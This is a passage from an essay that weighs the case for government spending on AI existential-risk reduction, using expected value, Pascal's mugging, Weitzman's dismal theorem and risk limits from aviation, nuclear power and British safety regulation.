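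In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan support this approach with examples from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download the tools for free, but defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems, and governments did not have to restrict the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful, as when teenagers brought down major websites, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. For biological weapons, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

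The same essay sets a higher standard of justification for what it calls extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An emergency order that stopped companies from releasing models would do all three, while a research programme does none of them.

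### Whether such measures are strong enough

The "no regret" policies still carry regret in Savage's sense. In the AI example, the safety programme costs almost nothing if AI is benign, so people who expect AI to be normal can accept it. But if AI is dangerous, the programme leaves 600 of the 1,000 units of loss in place. When a government adopts only measures that everyone accepts, the least worried group limits how strong those measures can be. If the pessimists are right, the measures may be popular and inexpensive but fail to prevent the catastrophe.

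The gap is widest for the worst outcomes. A society can recover from a power failure or a cyberattack and learn from it, but an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. Resilience can reduce the danger of extinction only by stopping an attack or accident before it grows that large. Narayanan and Kapoor include this kind of prevention in their definition of resilience, but most of their evidence concerns threats that left defenders time to adapt. Those cases are a poor guide to an AI system that could defeat the defenders the first time.

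*AI is Not Normal Technology* also uses expected value to argue that an unlikely catastrophe may deserve priority. However, it accepts that the essay it answers may be right in its policy conclusions about resilience, though more because AI is abnormal. Defenders need to keep improving their abilities because attackers will improve theirs. People who disagree about nearly everything else in the essay can therefore support some of the same measures, although their agreement does not make the measures sufficient.

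Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that stronger measures might not work either. According to the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Controls on nuclear weapons rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and they have still required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. They think the few months that controls might gain would be useful mainly for building defences.

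If they are right, the loss of 310 assumed for a halt in a dangerous world is far too low. A halt that removed only half of the danger would lead to a loss of 800, so even a government that followed maximin would choose the programme, which has a loss of 601. A halt would have to remove at least 70% of the danger to do better than the programme in a dangerous world. A pessimist who wants a halt therefore has to show that governments could enforce one that well. An optimist who rejects a halt because AI is probably a normal technology has not addressed whether governments could do so.

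## Whether low-probability risks deserve spending

Households and governments routinely pay to reduce risks of about 1 in 100 and about 1 in 10,000. Some people accept the break-even formula but refuse to apply it to AI because they think a catastrophe is too unlikely to spend money on, though "unlikely" can mean anything from about 1 in 100 to one in many billions. The serious objections to acting on small probabilities mostly concern odds of one in billions or less, where maximizing expected value can lead to bizarre choices.

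A fair comparison of two risks has to use the same period for both, since a risk of 1% a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

### Risks that people already pay to reduce

In the United States, homeowners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance if their area has at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. Governments also spend heavily to reduce a smaller risk, road crashes, which kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or 1 in 8,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of jet engines, which fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, or on perhaps one flight in 10,000 to 100,000. Airliners are still designed to be able to fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. The essay concludes that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or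 more just because it is small.

People sometimes treat such risks as zero. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a study in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson regards these responses as plainly foolish, and they are a reason to distrust the feeling that 1% is too small to matter.

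However, floods and road accidents happen repeatedly. A risk of 1 in 8,000 across a whole country produces tens of thousands of deaths every year, so spending on road safety reliably saves lives. An existential catastrophe can happen only once. The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a similar argument against maximising expected value. Doing so almost certainly gives a good average result over many repeated choices, but a person may never see that average in one short life. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less convincing in ethics, because how the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people.

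Wilkinson's reply is stronger for 1% risks than for much smaller ones. A government that ignored 100 separate risks of 1% each would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the disasters. That chance would fall to about 1% if each risk were 1 in 10,000, and to 1 in 10 million if each were 1 in a billion. A policy of preparing for 1% risks is therefore likely to prove useful eventually, but one for 1-in-a-billion risks almost certainly never will.

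### Planetary defence

The search for dangerous asteroids is a closer precedent for AI, because governments pay for it even though no asteroid has caused a large disaster in recorded history. The figures below approximate the ones NASA uses.

| Width of asteroid | Average time between impacts | Chance per century | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | A region |
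| 1 kilometre | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | Worldwide |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 1 in a million | Mass extinction |

NASA spent about $4 million on the search for dangerous asteroids in 2009, and its planetary defence budget has been above $100 million a year since 2019. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's path, in a test that cost about $325 million. NASA is also building a space telescope for the search, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

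The danger of extinction alone would not justify this budget if the government counted only American lives. A risk of one in a million per century is one in 100 million per year. Given the $3,400 trillion loss used earlier for the death of everyone in the United States, removing the whole risk would be worth $34 million a year. Valuing everyone in the world at the American rate would raise the figure to about $820 million. If only American lives count, the government has to justify the budget by smaller and more common impacts. Planetary defence is thus a precedent for limited spending on very small probabilities.

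Shulman and Thornley justify pandemic measures in a similar way. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their measures to cost. Such disasters happen about once a century, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented one. Preventing smaller accidents and misuse could likewise be part of the justification for AI safety spending.

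The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how officials treat a probability of about 1%. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. On 29 January 2025, after the estimated chance of an impact in 2032 had passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice, as its rules require at that level for any object more than 10 metres wide. The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 0.01% within a week.

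Astronomers were right to raise the probability of an impact before lowering it. At first they knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere within a long strip of space that included the Earth. As new observations shortened the strip, the Earth took up a larger share of it, so the probability rose. It fell sharply once the strip no longer included the Earth.

Under the network's threshold, a 1% chance can justify official action against a disaster far smaller than extinction, but estimates of AI risk are not based on comparable measurements.

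### Pascal's mugging

Expected value calculations count every outcome, however improbable. An outcome with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance can outweigh everything else if its value is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the resulting problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill vastly more people than there are atoms in the universe.

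A very large number can be simple to describe, so a threat against far more people is hardly more complicated than a threat against a few. If someone assigns lower probabilities to more complicated claims, as standard formal versions of Occam's razor require, then as the threat grows, the number of lives at stake will rise much faster than its probability falls. The natural reply that a bigger threat is less credible therefore does not solve the problem. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such remote possibilities control everything it did. He would not pay the mugger himself, but he could not satisfactorily explain why and left the problem open.

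*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger first offers to repay Pascal's money many times over. Pascal answers that the larger the promised sum, the less likely he is to receive it. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Because both numbers are finite, he can't refuse on the grounds that infinite values are suspect.

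### The cost of avoiding the mugging

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the obvious solution, ignoring minute probabilities, is harder than it looks. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then keeps offering new tickets, each with ten times as many years and a probability 0.1% lower than the last ticket's. Each exchange seems worth making because the reward grows tenfold while the odds barely change. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

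Any theory that ranks gambles with small chances of very large rewards must accept one of three unattractive conclusions. On a reckless, or fanatical, theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. On a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the reward, however large, justifies very slightly worse odds. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

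Timidity has consequences well beyond cases involving muggers. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where it would have worked, and 999 in the rest. This is clearly an improvement. She keeps making similar changes, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may rate this machine no better than the original, even though every change was an improvement.

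The usual way to be timid is to discount small probabilities, which means treating every probability below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Supporters have proposed very different thresholds. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, chose 1 in 10,000, while Monton, a modern defender of discounting, chose about one in two quadrillion.

The simplest version of discounting fails because anyone can divide an outcome into less likely parts. A 50% chance of ten years of happy life is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Ignoring each of these would mean ignoring the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting only the best and worst outcomes whose combined probability is below the threshold. This avoids the problem, but the rule is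 still timid.

Nicholas Smith, another defender of discounting, argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must let people treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that if rules must allow for small errors, they must also allow for small errors in the threshold. A person who may ignore any risk below the threshold may then ignore any below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually all risks.

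Another way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. Once the world is close to that limit, a larger payoff adds almost no value. But how close the world already is could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies. The value of ending poverty on Earth would then depend on people whom nobody here can observe or affect.

Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option, even in a case he finds uncomfortable. In that case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice however small the chance. He concedes that readers may find this harder to accept than the claim that no reward, however large, can make up for some small drop in probability. *Against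 Anti-Fanaticism* proposes a middle position that allows a person to have no settled preference between the two options. The donor could then save the life without having to ignore every remote chance.

Philosophers have not solved this problem, but a government needs to solve it before funding AI safety only if the case for funding depends on minute probabilities. The risk estimates in the expert surveys exceed even Buffon's threshold. The lowest group median, 0.12% from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, is 12 times that threshold.

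### The dismal theorem

Economists studying climate change faced a related problem. In 2009, Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of saving one more dollar for the future is infinite, because people might have lost nearly everything by the time they receive it.

The result depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its severity rises. Suppose the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2. An extra dollar is then worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its usual level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The table compares a "fat" tail, in which the probability falls slowly, with a "thin" one, in which it falls quickly.

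| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance (fat tail) | Chance × value | Chance (thin tail) | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The products shrink with the thin tail, so their sum stays close to 1.1, but with the fat tail each worse disaster adds ten times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Weitzman argued that fat tails arise when people learn about a system from limited data, because no finite amount of data can rule out extreme behaviour. He thought the problem might also affect other potential catastrophes, including "runaway computer systems".

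William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem's infinite result holds only if two conditions are both met: the tail is fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition implausible because it would require a society to pay almost anything to remove even the smallest chance of ruin from asteroids or any other source, which no society does.

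Weitzman accepted that the loss had to be capped. He suggested using something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole, and warned that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap. The break-even calculation already has such a cap because it values the deaths of all Americans at $3,400 trillion. The theorem therefore does not justify unlimited spending on AI safety, but it does support Weitzman's more modest warning that a cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong if it includes only the most likely outcomes.

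### Where AI risk falls

The survey medians for the probability of an AI catastrophe run from about 0.1% to 10%, which are not tiny probabilities. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century does not involve tiny probabilities either. Shulman and Thornley explain that it is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI within about a century and a 20% chance that such AI would lead to an existential catastrophe.

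Some sceptics think the argument for spending is a version of Pascal's wager. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the comparison because some people count everyone who might ever be born, which gives extinction an almost unlimited negative value. The conclusion would then be the same however small the probability. This is a fair criticism of people who argue that way. But the essay also observes that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic policy implications, so it disputes the estimates themselves. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to calling any argument with low odds and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. Large stakes alone do not make an argument fallacious, since few people would call insuring a house a mugging.

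A sceptic would need great confidence to claim that the risk is one in billions. If catastrophe required a series of independent steps, each with a 10% chance, it would take nine steps to bring the risk down to one in a billion. The sceptic would also have to be sure that no other route led to catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the sceptic's model is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000, however low the model's estimate.

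However, as with the forecast of an alien landing, such a doubt counts only if there is some reason for it, and Pascal has no reason to give the mugger's magic a 1% chance. In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, one reader suggests being suspicious of a probability when it is both extremely small and more or less invented. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a new telescope will prevent extinction could still count if it came from good data on asteroids.

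The essay instead favours lowering a weakly supported estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then using the lower figure in the ordinary way. A government that cut its estimate a hundredfold from 10% would arrive at 0.1%. At that level, the $100 billion programme would be worth its cost if it removed 3% of the risk, but not if it removed 1%. Doubt about the evidence changes how much the government should spend, but it does not make the risk from AI as improbable as the mugger's threat.

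### One contribution and the whole effort

Even if the risk of catastrophe is as high as 10%, the chance that one donor prevents it may be minute. Suppose that $100 billion removes 1% of the risk and that every dollar contributes equally. If the risk is 10%, a gift of $1,000 has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate in 2022, the chance is about 1 in 2.6 trillion.

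Voters face a similar problem. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of votes. With 150 million votes, that is between 1 in 150 million and 1 in 15 million. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 340 million people, the expected benefit of one vote is between about $230 and $2,300 in total across the country. A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result but increases the number of people who benefit, so the two effects cancel out.

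The example suggests that anyone who ignores risks below some threshold should apply that threshold to the joint effort. By the essay's estimate, crossing a road once without looking adds about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who dismissed that risk once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of injury. Similarly, if each employee's contribution to a safety programme were small enough to ignore, a government could justify cutting the employees one by one until it had cancelled the programme.

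Paying Pascal's mugger fails the same test, because he would be no more likely to have magic powers if everyone in the world gave him their wallets. AI safety research passes only if the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk. The comparison with voting is weakest here, because the votes together are certain to decide the election, while all the research together might achieve nothing.

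Donors who reject this reasoning and apply a threshold to their own gift still have to decide which threshold to use. Monton's would allow the $1,000 donation, but Buffon's would rule it out. If the risk is 0.38%, Buffon's would also rule out the whole $100 billion programme, which would lower the risk by only about 1 in 26,000.

### Counting everyone who might live

The calculations above count only people alive today. Some philosophers argue that an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the deaths it caused, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support at least a billion people for another billion years, which amounts to at least 10 million billion lives of 100 years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.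 In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and also argues that humanity could have a very long future if it gets through the present danger.

Stakes this large make small probabilities decisive again. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who needs no magic. He asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a drink, appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. Anyone who multiplies such chances by Bostrom's number of lives will struggle to explain why the stranger should refuse.

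The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that the higher the existential risk, the less it is worth to reduce it. A simple model shows why. Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and every century carries the same risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v ÷ r in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. An effort that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

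f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. If the risk is 20% in every century, people who survive this one can expect only four more, because another catastrophe will probably follow. A long future is likely only if the risk soon becomes very small and stays small.

Many who count future people expect the risk to fall, because they think humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, after which it will be able to protect itself. If the risk fell to 0.01% a century after this one, survival would be worth 10,000 centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth 100 centuries. In the constant-risk model, with the risk at 20% every century, the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000 because of an assumption about the distant future that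 nobody can test. Thorstad questions the assumption that the risk will fall so sharply. Someone who expects advanced AI to guard humanity against every other danger has a reason to accept it, but would need to explain why the protection would last.

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also objects that estimates like Bostrom's concern the risk over humanity's whole future, whereas people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk per century below about 2 in a million over that time, which one generation's safety research cannot guarantee.

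The choice of whom to count matters more to some decisions than to others. The next table shows the cost of preventing one expected death among people alive today, assuming that $100 billion removes 1% of the risk.

| Risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Cost per life, counting everyone alive | Cost per life, counting only Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,000 | $290,000 |
| 3% | $41,000 | $980,000 |
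| 0.38% | $320,000 | $7.7 million |
| 1 in a million | $1.2 billion | $29 billion |

A US agency that values a life at $10 million can approve the programme at any of the first three estimates without considering future generations or other countries. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has to compare it with charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that the foundation prevents a child's death for about $3,710. If the donor counts only people alive today, bed nets save more lives per dollar even if the risk from AI is 10%. AI safety would be the better choice only if the money removed more of the risk than assumed, or if the donor gave weight to people not yet born.

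That weight does not have to be astronomical. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 1% of a century of human life. If that century is worth as much as the lives of everyone alive today, the programme costs about $1,200 for each life's worth of value, less than the malaria estimate. The figure is the same whether the risk is 10% or 0.38%, because a lower risk leaves less to remove but makes the expected future longer. The figure assumes that AI is the only existential risk. Other dangers would shorten the expected future and make the programme less valuable.

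The case for much more drastic policies does depend on astronomical stakes. Shulman and Thornley's examples include paying researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose very small risks, building colonies whose residents could never leave, and cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for such projects. They argue that a government could avoid these sacrifices by funding whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and would still reduce existential risk by almost as much. This is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction in risk, but less so if the main danger comes from AI systems that only a long and costly halt to development could prevent.

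## What aviation and other engineering fields show

People who want stricter rules for AI often borrow the standards of aviation. They ask whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have worked out how much risk a company may impose on others and how much it must spend to reduce that risk. Their rules offer a way to judge the AI estimates without starting from expected value.

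### The plane with a 10% chance of crashing

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened their New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, with this question and wrote that technology companies were in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane". Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group. Raskin also asked the presenter Lester Holt the question in a television interview that month. Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!", according to *Video Link*, a forum post about the interview.

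The 10% comes from the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey. The essay describes the respondents as more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes them more plainly as people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021. The project wrote to about 4,271 such people, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part.

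AI Impacts asked random subsets of these people different questions about extinction. One subset gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance or to a tendency to find more specific stories more believable. The essay's "half" fits only the question about control. On a broader question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 25%, whom the essay does not mention, gave zero.

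The analogy assumes that the respondents know AI as well as engineers know their plane, that the passengers can refuse to board, and that the flight offers nothing worth a 10% chance of death.

Most respondents were not in the position of the plane's engineers. A researcher who published a paper on image recognition in 2021 had no special knowledge of a future system more capable than any human, which nobody had yet designed. But some people much closer to the work give figures at least as high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. It also reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10% within a decade and said in a post that the company still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. These are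 prominent individuals, not a sample of AI developers. Some observers dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, but it would make no sense to suspect an aircraft engineer of marketing if she warned that her own plane might crash.

Airline passengers can refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with advanced AI. Häggström (2025) makes consent central to a similar example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A taxi driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and the driver's question gives them the chance to. With AI, that choice belongs to governments, so the analogy bears on public policy rather than personal caution.

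The boarding analogy is also mainly an argument for restriction, because refusing to board corresponds to halting or delaying AI development. Investing in safety corresponds to paying engineers to find and repair the fault, and a passenger who has to travel has the most reason to want that.

Saving five minutes is not worth a 1% chance of death to the taxi passenger, but a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. Harari and colleagues grant that AI could help to defeat cancer and solve energy problems, but reply that the height of a "skyscraper of benefits" does not matter if its foundation collapses. That is true after a collapse, but beforehand people have to weigh a 90% chance that the foundation holds against a 10% chance that it fails. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for faster growth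 ranged from 0.001% to 45%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. We can't work out where in that range a society should be from people's instinct to refuse to board a risky flight.

The 10% also refers to a much longer period than a flight. *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened* notes that a Boeing 737 Max 8 takes off about three times a day. With a 10% risk on each flight, it would typically crash within days. The survey question had no end date, but if a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 1 in 950 a year. That is far lower than the plane's risk, but still far higher than people accept from industry.

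### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety figure is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to British regulators who certified the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To avoid having to add up every hazard, the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

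(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The figure began as a rough division of the accident rate people already tolerated. Regulators have kept it because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe. The FAA uses the same categories and limits as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and both allow less harmful failures to be more likely.

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
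|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so they rely on redundancy. If two systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But a fire, a bird strike or a mechanic's repeated mistake could disable both systems at once, so manufacturers have to look for such common causes. They must also show that no single failure would lead to catastrophe, and a low calculated probability does not normally exempt a failure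 from this rule. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, adds that a single protective technique, such as a backup system, is seldom adequate.

The FAA warns against relying on the number alone. A design that meets the limit still does not pass if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can happen, and the limit is not a target for the accident rate. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours in all. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. But if the design had 100 such possible failures, the fleet would be expected to suffer about nine catastrophic accidents.

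The FAA also deals with hazards that it can't quantify. It exempts escape slides and emergency lighting from the probability rules because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely each one is. Manufacturers must instead build in particular features or pass specific reliability tests. Complex software raises a similar difficulty. In 1998, an advisory group worried that the methods used for conventional equipment might miss dangers in highly integrated electronic systems. Manufacturers and the FAA have since added checks on how engineers write, implement and verify a system's requirements. Aviation's experience suggests that regulators can require safety work without first agreeing on a probability.

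### Nuclear targets and the British limits

Nuclear regulators set targets for the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, which contains the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and international guidance recommends 1 in 100,000 for new plants. Analysts estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The historical rate is higher than the US benchmark. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, a rate of about 1 in 4,000. All five reactors were designed before regulators adopted the benchmark. Three of them were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out cooling at all three. An analysis that treated the reactors as independent would have missed that risk.

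Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial risks, starts instead from the chance that a particular person will die. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major chemical accidents, traces this approach to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. That document divided risks into three regions, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

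An activity that gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, whatever its benefits. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable, and regulators don't usually require further action. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

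ALARP demands more than an ordinary cost-benefit test. A measure that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit fails the ordinary test, but a company may still have to adopt it because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. There is no fixed ratio, but analysts often use factors between 2 and 10, with higher factors for greater risks. Some safety engineers doubt that industry uses the limits well. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes the practice. Comparing these industries with AI can easily lead to further mistakes.

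### AI estimates on the British scale

To place an AI estimate on this scale, one has to convert it into an annual risk. If the annual risk, a, is the same every year, the total risk over n years is

1 − (1 − a)^n

The 2022 tournament's forecasts covered about 78 years. Averaged over that period, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year.

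| Estimate | Annual risk | Place on the British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Concerned group, 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | Unacceptable |
| Evan Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | More than 1 in 95 | Unacceptable |

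The sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which some people might survive, so their figures somewhat overstate the risk of death.

The annual limits can also be converted into totals for the 78 years to 2100. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 0.78%, and 1 in a million a year adds up to about 0.008%. The risk from AI would therefore be broadly acceptable only if the chance of extinction by 2100 were below 0.008%, about a fifteenth of even the sceptical group's figure.

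The AI experts' estimate is above the upper limit, and the superforecasters' is below it. If the experts are right, a regulator that followed the British rules would normally stop the activity until its operators had made it safer. If the superforecasters are right, the activity could continue, but the operators would have to pay for every reasonably practicable reduction in risk. The disagreement affects whether companies may keep developing AI, but they would have to invest in safety under either estimate.

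ALARP also lowers the probability at which a programme becomes worth funding. The $100 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk breaks even at a probability of 0.29%. If its cost may be up to three times its benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, just below the sceptical group's estimate. If its cost may be up to ten times its benefit, the threshold falls to 0.029%.

Constant annual risk is an assumption made for convenience. Today's AI systems probably can't cause extinction, and the danger may be concentrated in the years when much more capable systems first appear. If all of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk fell within one decade, the annual risk in that decade would be about 1 in 2,600, which is above the British maximum even though the average over 78 years is below it.

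Most people would survive a lesser catastrophe, so each person's risk of dying in one is lower than the chance that it happens. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 1 in 1,400 a year. If exactly a tenth died, each person's annual risk would be about 1 in 14,000, which is within the ALARP band, and it would be higher if more people died.

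The limits for individual risk also don't account for how many people would die together. HSE's separate guideline for accidents at a single industrial site regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its annual probability is above about 1 in 5,000. The AI experts' 3% works out to about twice that annual probability, for an event that would kill everyone. Even the superforecasters' lower figure would look much worse if the permitted frequency fell as the number of deaths rose, but HSE did not design the guideline for extinction, and we can't confidently extend it that far.

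Comparing AI with aviation by the hour would make AI look much safer than it is. The experts' estimate of a 3% risk by 2100 is only about 1 in 22 million per hour, which is below aviation's limit of 1 in 10 million for all system failures combined. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers accident rates per hour to rates per flight because time of exposure "relates best to our lives". But passengers face the aviation risk only while they are flying. At the limit, someone who flies 50 hours a year would have an annual risk of 1 in 200,000. The estimated annual risk from AI is nearly 80 times as high, because people would be exposed to it every hour of the year.

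### Physics, crashes and nuclear costs

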